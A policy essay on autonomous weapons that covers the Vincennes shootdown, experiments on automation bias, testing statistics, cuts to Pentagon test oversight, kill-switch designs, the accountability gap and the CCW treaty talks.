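The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) uses data tapes from the USS Vincennes to reconstruct the crew's mistakes. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and hard turns were throwing equipment about. The airliner took off from an airport that Iranian fighters also used and headed towards the ship. An operator selected the airliner on the display but left the query equipment aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds.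 The equipment picked up a military code, perhaps from an aircraft on the ground there, and the operator reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter.

The airliner was climbing along an established air route, and the ship's computers recorded the climb correctly. But a petty officer began reporting that it was descending and speeding up. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to the captain without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the altitude increasing. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the petty officer to distort the data unconsciously. Arkin later cited this effect, known as "scenario fulfillment", in his case for robots.

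Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the aircraft for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision. Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was ignoring warnings and could have attacked from its actual altitude. If Crowe was right, even a crew that read every display correctly might have killed the passengers. Crowe also concluded that Iran bore the main responsibility, though the American military was judging its own conduct.

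The investigators recommended showing altitude on the ship's large screens, making the query equipment follow whichever aircraft an operator selects, and studying the effects of combat stress. They also wanted exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners, so crews would practise holding fire.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. The investigation does not support the paper's claim that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified a civilian airliner. Aegis measured the flight accurately, but it could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do that. Their mistake was more a failure to look at the 's data than a rejection of its advice. Still, the case shows why simply telling operators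 to distrust their equipment is a bad remedy for the Patriot accidents, because the Vincennes crew needed to rely on theirs more.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accident investigations cannot show how often people wrongly defer to a machine, because nobody investigates the cases that end without an accident. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

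In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence, since people with a little knowledge think they understand AI but do not yet know its limits.

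Changing an answer is not always a mistake, though, because someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

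| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Average score for knowledge and experience of AI (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and thought their military education probably helped, but could not prove it. A simpler explanation, suggested by the table, is that the cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft and so had less reason to change their minds.

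The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-placed trust, which it would be in real life if the description were true. In the experiment, however, the "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were relying on an assurance unrelated to its accuracy. The Patriot crews had also received assurances about their system.

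Horowitz and Kahn had argued that there was no reason to expect military staff to differ from the public on this task. The cadets did differ, so figures from the public are a poor guide to how often soldiers will defer to a machine. Cadets are an imperfect guide too, because they were students who volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit and typically finished in 12 minutes. They were in no danger, and their mistakes could not kill anyone.

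These experiments probably differ most from real operations in how often the machine errs. Its advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a weapon in service may be right for months. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. An American general described the operator's problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". To measure how operators perform in those conditions, researchers would have to test experienced operators on long watches in which the system is almost always right.

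### One flaw in many weapons

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warned that autonomous weapons might prove uncontrollable in real conditions. According to Markoff (2016), in *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, the causes Scharre had in mind were design failures, hacking, and enemies who feed a weapon false signals or otherwise manipulate it. Any of these could affect every copy of a weapon at once.

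Suppose 1,000 soldiers guard 1,000 checkpoints, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of shooting at an innocent driver on a given night. There will be one such shooting a night on average, and hardly ever more than five. Now replace the soldiers with 1,000 robots that run the same program. On any night there is a one-in-1,000 chance that some unforeseen condition, such as an unusual fog, will make every robot shoot at an innocent driver. The average is still one shooting a night, but the robots shoot at 1,000 drivers on one night out of 1,000 and at none on the rest, so a month of trials would probably not reveal the fault.

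According to Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think*, Scharre's answer was to keep humans in the loop. A person can act as a circuit breaker, who sees that something is wrong and cuts the weapons off before the fault has run its course. If the person only supervises, the number of wrongful attacks before the weapons stop is roughly

number of weapons × attacks per minute × minutes until someone stops them

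Suppose a fault makes 20 robotic guns each attack a bystander every five minutes. The guns will make 60 wrongful attacks if the supervisors take 15 minutes to notice and intervene, and eight if they take two minutes. If a person has to approve each attack, there may be none, as long as that person recognises the mistake.

That condition is hard to meet. A hacker who can feed the weapon false data may also be able to falsify the operator's display, and jamming can block an order to stop. People's mistakes are not always independent of one another either. Every Patriot crew had learned to trust the same software, so another crew might well have fired at the Tornado too. The standby order after that shootdown was itself a circuit breaker, and it failed because the person operating it misunderstood how it worked.

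### Approving a machine's list of targets

Human approval can also become a formality when a machine produces targets faster than people can examine them. An officer who receives 100 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each, even without a break.

The most disputed example comes from Gaza, where the Israeli military has used two decision aids, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Neither is an autonomous weapon. According to early press reports, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike after Lavender suggested a target. The Israeli military denied that software chose whom to attack and said that its analysts had to check every target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions in seconds are probably wrong. They say the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence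 levels its commanders had accepted.

If so, the most important human decision was how much confidence to require, and it was made before any officer looked at a name. Commanders who accept a low level of confidence will send reviewers more civilians' names, and even a careful reviewer who applies the same low standard will approve many of them. The public evidence does not establish how long the reviews took or how many of the approved targets were mistakes, but it does show why knowing that a human approved a target is of little use without knowing what that person examined.

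American forces face the same pressure. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help find targets, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Much of the work it saves is probably tedious data collection. But with a hundredth of the staff, fewer people who might notice a mistake will see a target before the strike.

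### A soldier's case for human judgment

Ray Ramos, who led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes one of its mistakes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. In August 2009 the platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position, wounding two Rangers.

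Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would not let a machine make the decision. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that close combat on the ground requires someone to work out what people intend. A child crouching at the roadside may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. In his view, AI can calculate probabilities but cannot exercise judgment, however much data it has.

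His own story supports the other side at least as well. An experienced leader with good information and elite troops still shot at the wrong people, and mistaken identity also caused much of the civilian harm in Afghanistan. No one knows whether a machine would have done better on that ridge, and one firefight cannot establish the claim that AI can never make such judgments.

The essay is more persuasive about what happened next. Ramos learned of the mistake from a panicked radio call and immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. People in charge can respond to news that no designer planned for and immediately change what they are doing. This is a good reason to keep people supervising weapons even where machines shoot more accurately, though their response can help only people the weapon has not yet hit.

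### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs enough time to check a target and stop the attack, but extra time helps only if there is something to check. Even a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado that the Patriot crew shot down, because new data would have changed its classification. The Vincennes crew had seven minutes but never compared the spoken reports with the altitude shown on their consoles.

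Operators should get at least some of their information from outside the weapon. An operator who sees only a symbol marked "missile" can do little except agree or guess. A link to headquarters, a second sensor or a list of friendly flights lets the operator check whether the weapon is wrong. The display must also make the decisive fact easy to find. The crew of the USS Vincennes could not easily find the aircraft's altitude on theirs.

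Training has to include false alarms. Hawley wanted operators to spend years building expertise on difficult cases and learning from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. That is expensive, and it undermines one of the main attractions of automation, the hope that armies can manage with fewer and less experienced people.

Finally, supervisors need the authority to refuse, and the weapon should hold fire if they do nothing. Patriot's automatic mode fired unless the operator intervened, so a confused or distracted operator had in effect agreed to shoot. There is less evidence about authority than about the other conditions, because neither the Patriot nor the Vincennes inquiry describes an operator who objected to firing and was overruled. But crews who have learned to engage early are unlikely to object, even if they have the formal authority to do so.

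Some weapons cannot meet these conditions. Hawley accepted that a battery facing a mass of incoming ballistic missiles has to run almost by itself, since checking each missile would overwhelm its operators. People then have to restrain the weapon beforehand, through its settings, its location and measures such as the safe return corridors for friendly aircraft that the Defense Science Board recommended. A force cannot direct the residents of a town as it can its own aircraft, so a weapon that attacks people there would depend much more on a supervisor who has time to check its targets.

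## Testing safeguards and answering for their failure

Lin and colleagues pointed out that an army can't release armed robots with faults and repair them after complaints, as companies often do with software, because the first sign of a fault may be a death. They called this the first-generation problem, and admitted that an army might "paradoxically need to use the first deaths" to measure the risk to civilians. They proposed staged testing, which raises the questions of how many tests are enough, who runs them, and who answers for a death that the tests failed to prevent.

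### What went wrong at Lohatla

Lin and colleagues cited the South African anti-aircraft gun that killed nine soldiers on 12 October 2007 as evidence that military robots had already killed people by mistake. The defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), described eight guns standing 20 metres apart at the Lohatla training centre. The gun on the far right stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started again, it swung left and fired 15 to 20 shots along the line in under a second. The accident also injured 15 soldiers, one more than Lin and colleagues reported.

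The crews were using the gun's manual mode that day, in which they aim the barrels and clamp them in place. The gun also has an electric mode, in which a computer keeps the barrels within set boundaries. Early press coverage, such as The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), had suggested a software glitch.

The army's board of inquiry found a mechanical cause. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A pin had failed earlier on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins. Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* that the inquiry and the police ruled out both software and human negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed about negligence because he believed the gun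 lacked its end-stops, which prevent it from turning outside a set arc.

The accident is therefore not evidence about autonomous targeting, and Lin and colleagues, writing eleven months after these findings, should not have listed it as a failure of military robotics. The accident is still useful evidence about safeguards. Two days earlier, another battery had completed the same exercise without an accident, firing 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns, or at least 4,000 in total. Once the gun began to swing, nobody could have switched it off in time. End-stops might have saved the soldiers even though no one there knew about the pins.

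### How many trials are enough

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong thing in a fraction *p* of its missions. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want to claim, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below 1 in 1,000 need enough trials that a weapon with exactly that failure rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

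To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 trials in all, with no other failures. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A weapon that meets the 1 in 1,000 limit can still fail the 3,000-trial test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once.

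Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that an American programme that began in December 2025 aims to buy about 340,000 small drones in two years, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth eventually wants to field millions of autonomous systems. If 340,000 drones each flew one autonomous mission at that failure rate, about 340 would attack the wrong target.

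The trials also have to resemble the missions. If an army expects snow on 1% of its missions, its testers might run 30 of the 3,000 trials in snow. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate in snow is below about one in ten. If the army then sends the weapon to fight in a northern winter, the claim of 1 in 1,000 no longer applies. The 4,000 rounds fired at Lohatla had the same weakness, because they did not amount to 4,000 tests of how the turning gear behaves after a repair.

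Trials cannot cover every combination of weather, terrain, vehicles and human behaviour. A computer can simulate thousands of missions overnight, while a test range might allow ten a day, but a simulation contains only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

An enemy can also choose some of the conditions the robot operates in. A fault that would appear by chance once in 1,000 missions could appear in most of them once the enemy learns what triggers it. Testers can have an opposing team look for such faults, but an enemy with more time may find ones the team missed.

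Even a perfect set of trials is evidence about only one version of the software. If engineers retrain the weapon to recognise camouflaged launchers, the new version may make mistakes the old one didn't, and the trials may have to start again. If they change only the radio, they can sometimes show that targeting is unaffected and keep the old results. This is much harder after retraining a neural network, because retraining can change its response to almost any image. An army that retrained its weapons every month would need about 100 new trials a day to keep making the same claim.

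### What official studies recommended

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) responded to a US Air Force request for advice on these problems. Armed forces traditionally divide testing into a developmental stage, which checks a design as engineers build it, and an operational stage, in which troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. The committee concluded that this division does not work for AI, because a system that keeps learning in service needs testing throughout its life. It wanted fielded systems to have instruments that record their performance and any changes. It also recommended a senior official with authority over AI testing, and measures of how well people and machines work together, including whether users' trust is justified.

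The committee found that the Air Force was not ready for this. Its testing of AI was mostly improvised, and it had no service-wide group of AI experts. The committee also found that testers often don't know what requirements to test a changing system against, a problem that money alone won't solve. For an autonomous weapon, somebody would have to decide how many wrongful attacks are acceptable, and the Pentagon's directive gives no figure.

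The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) set procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Guidebooks on developmental testing followed in 2025. In March that year the Washington research institute CNAS (2025) recommended that testers revise their measures as they learn, since a good technical score for one component may be a poor guide to performance in battle. It also said safety rules for tests should reflect the lower risk to people when a vehicle with no crew fails. That could make trials cheaper and so allow more of them.

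In December 2025 GAO, the congressional audit office, made 13 recommendations on weapons testing in general, including involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly with digital models of a weapon. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By the following August it had acted on none of them, according to a letter from lawmakers published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

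Monitoring in service is also uncertain, although KJZZ reported that six of the ten officials in the GAO's survey of military AI projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon's operational test office issued the manual of December 2024 and lost most of its staff six months later. Congress created the office in 1983, after expensive weapons had failed in tests or when soldiers used them. The armed services run most of their own tests, and the office oversees them and reports to Congress.

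In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025), Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days. He wrote that some of its functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office then had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 its staff was back up to 45.

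GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, found that the cuts had left the office less able to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and had lost access to test data for about two months. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office had lost a unit responsible for emerging technologies and lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that autonomous weapons have to withstand. The office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track that skips some of the usual buying steps.

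These figures do not prove that unsafe weapons have reached the troops. Some programmes left the list because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and the auditors described a risk without identifying a faulty weapon in service. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might make the office's second opinions worse without affecting safety, because the services would still do the testing. That argument is reasonable for weapons the services know well but less convincing for autonomous ones, given how little capacity the National Academies found in the Air Force only two years before the cuts.

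Outsiders can also now see less of the test results. The test office published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but by the end of July the Pentagon had removed all the office's annual reports from its website, according to the lawmakers' letter. Terrill (2026) reported the change in late August in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The lawmakers argued that the law requires an unclassified version and that Congress had always meant the public to see it.

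The Pentagon officials setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command also want to learn from use. In a letter of 19 October quoted by MeriTalk, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand and which to cut. Combat is the best test of whether a drone can survive jamming, but it is a bad place to discover that a drone mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, because the military would learn of the error only after it had killed people. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic testing before a force fields an autonomous weapon, but the value of that protection depends on how many capable people are left to check the tests.

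### A switch that the enemy can reach

If testing can't find every fault, the owners of a weapon will want a way to stop it. A remote kill switch works only after something has gone wrong, and Lin and colleagues also saw that an enemy who learned to operate it could shut down an army's robots in the middle of a battle. But a weapon without one may keep attacking until it runs out of fuel or ammunition, and its owners cannot recall it if a ceasefire begins.

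Encryption solves part of this problem. If the weapon accepts only commands signed with a secret key, an enemy can't forge them without stealing the key, perhaps by capturing a control station. Encryption doesn't prevent jamming, though, because a jammer can drown out a signal without decoding it.

Designers can also change what the weapon does when it receives no signal. A weapon with an ordinary kill switch keeps going until it receives an order to stop, so jamming it removes its owner's control. Designers can instead make the weapon stop unless its operator renews permission, say every 30 seconds. Jamming would then end the mission.

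A time limit needs no radio. It won't prevent the first wrongful attack, but it limits how long a fault can keep causing such attacks. Self-deactivation disables weapons left behind, which might otherwise attack or explode long after the battle. The 1996 rules on anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery provide a legal precedent. At least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must disable the rest so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup can fail in at most 1% of those.

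Under default hold-fire, a weapon attacks only when specified conditions are met. This rule works badly for some jobs. If a ship's gun waits for more information about an incoming missile, the missile may destroy the ship. The Patriot's automatic mode fired by default for a similar reason.

| Safeguard | If the enemy jams the radio | If the software is confident but wrong | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
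| Remote kill switch | Fails | Helps if someone notices in time | The enemy may seize it |
| Permission that must be renewed | Stops the weapon | Helps if someone notices in time | Jamming defeats the weapon |
| Time limit | Still works | Limits repeated attacks | The mission may end too early |
| Self-deactivation | Still works | Prevents harm only after the mission | The weapon may be lost |
| Default hold-fire | Still works | Fails | The weapon misses real targets |

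An army can combine these safeguards. A munition might hold fire when target identification is uncertain, need fresh permission every 30 seconds and shut down after 20 minutes whatever happens. Unlike target recognition, the timer is simple enough to test thoroughly. Engineers could run it 3,000 times on a bench, in heat, cold and vibration, and the results would still be valid after a change to the targeting software, as long as that software had no control over the timer. Like an end-stop on a gun, the timer can limit the damage from a fault that nobody predicted.

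### Who answers for the deaths

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) is the best-known statement of the responsibility gap, the claim that nobody can fairly be held to account for some of the harm an autonomous weapon does. He started from the view that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. He thought it unfair to blame programmers who had warned the army that the machine might choose wrongly, or who could not foresee what it would later learn. He also thought it unfair to blame a commander who did not control the machine's choice, and pointless to punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Since that left nobody to hold responsible, he concluded that using such a weapon was wrong.

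Lin and colleagues agreed with him about punishing robots. They noted that the law can punish a company, even though it has no body, because companies exist to make money and a fine takes some of it away. A robot has no comparable interest. Destroying a robot that has killed somebody would only stop it from killing again.

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic turned the moral argument into a legal one in *Mind the Gap* (2015). They accepted that a court could convict someone who deliberately used a robot to kill civilians. If the killings were unintended, they expected that neither the commander nor the programmer would be held criminally liable, and that civil claims would usually fail because of immunities and the difficulty of proving a defect.

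A hypothetical accident shows how well the replies work. Suppose an army has a munition that hunts mobile rocket launchers and has passed 3,000 trials. The manufacturer retrains it to recognise camouflaged launchers, and the army's procurement office accepts the new version after 200 simulated runs without an error. None of those runs included a concrete pump, a lorry with a long folding boom on its back. A colonel checks a valley with a camera drone, finds no civilians, and sends the munition to search it for 20 minutes. A building crew then drives in on a farm track, and the munition dives on their concrete pump and kills three people.

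The legal doctrine of command responsibility covers superiors who knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and did not prevent or punish them. It does not fit here because a munition cannot commit a crime. A court could try the colonel for deciding to launch, but the colonel made that decision carefully. A signature of the kind Arkin's responsibility advisor collected would prove only who launched the munition, which nobody disputes. The exception that Lin and colleagues made for faults by a programmer or manufacturer would probably cover the colonel too.

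The answer changes if another munition hit a concrete pump a week earlier and the colonel had read the report, because launching again without looking for building sites might then be reckless. Command responsibility is therefore also difficult to apply to the first generation of a weapon, since it is hard to blame a commander for an error that nobody has seen the weapon make.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so the families would not have to identify a guilty individual. But the state owes compensation under the laws of war only if it broke them, and an honest mistake after feasible precautions may not be a violation. The families' best argument is that the army failed to take precautions when it accepted a retrained weapon on so little evidence. Two hundred clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, which is fifteen times the upper limit from the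 original trials. Even with a good case, the families would probably need their own government to pursue it, because individuals can seldom sue a foreign state over an attack in war.

**Product liability.** Lin and colleagues explained that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew about or to take proper care over one it should have foreseen. Courts can also divide the blame, for example 60% to the company that retrained the munition and 40% to the office that accepted it. Dividing the blame suits the accident better than searching for one culprit. However, the company could reply that it had followed its industry's usual practice, and there may be no settled practice for a new kind of weapon. American law also protects many military contractors that built what the government approved and disclosed the dangers they knew about.

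The Lohatla accident shows how weak this route can be even with an ordinary gun. The inquiry found that the manufacturer had not reported the earlier pin failure, which looks like a clear failure to warn. But when Lekota announced the findings, he did not name the company and had not decided whether to act against it.

A log of the munition's decisions does not make anyone liable, but the other remedies depend on having one. It could show which software version the munition was running, what its camera recorded, its confidence level, and who had approved the update on what evidence. The munition's memory is destroyed when it explodes, so it would have to transmit the log first, and jamming could prevent that. Someone outside the army also has to be able to read the log. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, the South African opposition politician Pieter Groenewald was still demanding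 answers about the gun's safety pins and who was responsible.

On these facts, probably nobody would be punished, including the colonel. The same can happen when a faulty artillery shell lands on a house, so the gap in criminal law is not unique to autonomous weapons. Sparrow could answer that a shell does not select its target. The more practical difference is that an autonomous weapon's choice of target depends on the people who collect its training data, retrain it, test it, approve it and launch it. Each of them can take reasonable care over their own part while nobody is responsible for the result.

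A government could close much of the accountability gap for victims by promising in advance to compensate civilians whenever one of its autonomous weapons selects the wrong target, without requiring proof of fault. It could also require one named official to approve every software version and publish the number of test runs it went through. Neither measure would satisfy someone who wants a culprit punished. But an official who accepted 200 runs instead of 3,000 would have to defend that decision, and the risk of having to pay compensation would give the government a financial reason to fund the full 3,000.

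## How the recommendations entered the international debate

Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Several recommendations from the policy reports resemble passages in the texts these talks produced. The resemblance alone doesn't prove influence, because diplomats could have thought of an off switch, for example, on their own. A citation, an invitation to a report's author or a phrase that drafters reused is better evidence.

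### How the talks began

The order of events suggests that the early critics put the subject on the agenda. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic called for a ban in November 2012, and Christof Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council in May 2013. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that in November 2013 the CCW's parties told their chairperson to convene experts "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. The case is strongest for Heyns, because governments had formally debated his report at the Council less than six months earlier.

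Moving the subject to a weapons treaty also narrowed it. Heyns's mandate covered killings by police as well as soldiers, while the CCW deals only with armed conflict. The CCW therefore mostly excludes the case of a ruler who sends robots against protesters, which gave Human Rights Watch one of its better arguments. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross was still warning, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that weapons built to target people might be used in policing.

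Delegates heard several of the main authors in person at the expert meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016. Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey argued their opposing cases at the first meeting, in May 2014. Patrick Lin, the first author of the Cal Poly report, spoke in 2015 about the right to life and the Martens clause, an old rule that the "principles of humanity" protect people even where no treaty covers a weapon. Heyns spoke in 2016.

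It is harder to show that the negotiators took anything from the reports. For example, the draft that the talks had produced by December 2025 contains the Martens clause, but in almost the same words as the CCW's 1980 preamble, so the drafters could have taken it from there rather than from Lin.

### Humanitarian benefits and eleven principles

At the end of 2016 the parties replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party could attend. In March 2018 the United States gave the group a paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons. The paper listed munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians, better estimates of a strike's effects, more accurate automated targeting, and machines that reduce the need to fire at once in self-defence.

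The last item resembles one of Arkin's reasons for preferring robots, which also appears in the Cal Poly report. But American forces had their own experience of killing civilians in hurried self-defence, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the delegation took the idea from either source. The paper also cited these benefits to argue that governments should not stigmatise or ban a technology that might spare civilians, whereas Arkin wanted a moratorium.

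The group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the parties endorsed all eleven that November. Under the principles, the laws of war apply fully to these weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. Other principles cover hacking, theft by terrorists and risk assessment. Under another, states should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law. This is the closest the talks came to endorsing the American paper or Arkin. The principles also state that the weapons should not be treated as if they were people.

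None of the principles specifies how much control a person must have. The principle on human-machine interaction allows that interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, which suits ministries that rely on testing and training as well as those that want an operator watching. This is probably why everyone could accept the principles. Two years later, the parties still could not agree on anything more, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported from the review conference of December 2021.

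They influenced the December 2025 draft, which repeats almost word for word the principle that accountability cannot pass to machines and that states should consider this across a weapon's entire life cycle.

### Two meanings of "two-tier"

The Red Cross's two-tier proposal of 2021 gave the talks their present structure. Several European governments submitted their own two-tier paper in 2022, and Stop Killer Robots now considers the approach common ground among states.

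The two proposals have less in common than their shared label suggests. The Red Cross's upper tier, which bans unpredictable weapons and those that target people, would be new law and would cover some uses that a lawyer might defend under present rules. The 2022 paper's upper tier covers weapons that could not comply with the laws of war, or that would act wholly outside human control. The first group is already illegal to use, and armies would give up almost nothing under a ban on the second.

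The narrower version has mostly prevailed. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, prohibits attacks on civilians, weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, and weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The last prohibition partly reflects the concern about unpredictability, but the words "as required by IHL" tie it to existing duties. The Red Cross asked in August for additions so that the text would not "merely restate" the law.

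### What the drafters wrote, and what they cut

The group worked on this text from 2024 to 2026, with ten days of formal meetings a year, under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. Campaigners and the Red Cross could not vote but had regular access to the drafting. In September 2025, delegations discussed Red Cross wording on how such weapons identify and attack targets, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes an online session in January at which in den Bosch explained his latest changes to observers.

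The definition covers a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without operator intervention. On the final day, in den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function. By that test, a ship's gun with an automatic mode seems to count even when the crew fires it by hand. The Pentagon's directive places more emphasis on how the owners intend to use a weapon.

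In another respect the definition looks American. According to the UN's automatic transcript of 4 September 2026, in den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that people have picked out themselves, such as "a particular formation". A class of targets from which the weapon chooses does not qualify. The directive makes the same distinction, between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. In den Bosch named no source, but the phrase and the example both match the directive so closely that coincidence is unlikely.

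The group adopted its report by consensus. The official date is Friday 4 September, though the delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday, after in den Bosch had proposed that they "stop the clock". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the text lost before adoption. With the Red Cross's account of an earlier cut, the main changes are these:

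| Subject | In the drafts | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular" the laws of war | Narrowed to the laws of war |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | References to design and development deleted |
| Predictability | Weapons had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Deleted |
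| Targets | Military objects only | Gone by July 2026 |

Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker wording. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that Washington wanted flexibility on the exercise of human judgment. Austria complained a week later that a few delegations had introduced some fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch still thought what remained was enough to start negotiations.

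### The fate of each recommendation

**Human judgment** survived as a compromise in the December draft, which requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Judgment" is the Pentagon's term, "control" is the campaigners', and the British policy of June 2022 had already used "context-appropriate". Article 36 had submitted its case for meaningful human control to the CCW, so "control" has a documented route into the phrase, but the word "meaningful" was dropped. Both in den Bosch and the Turkish delegate spoke in September of "control and human judgment", which makes it less clear whether the control has to be human.

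Turkey accepted the phrase, but its delegate then stated that the wording set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control in every phase of use. The text could pass without anyone else agreeing with that reading, and a campaigner can read the same words as a promise of real control over each attack.

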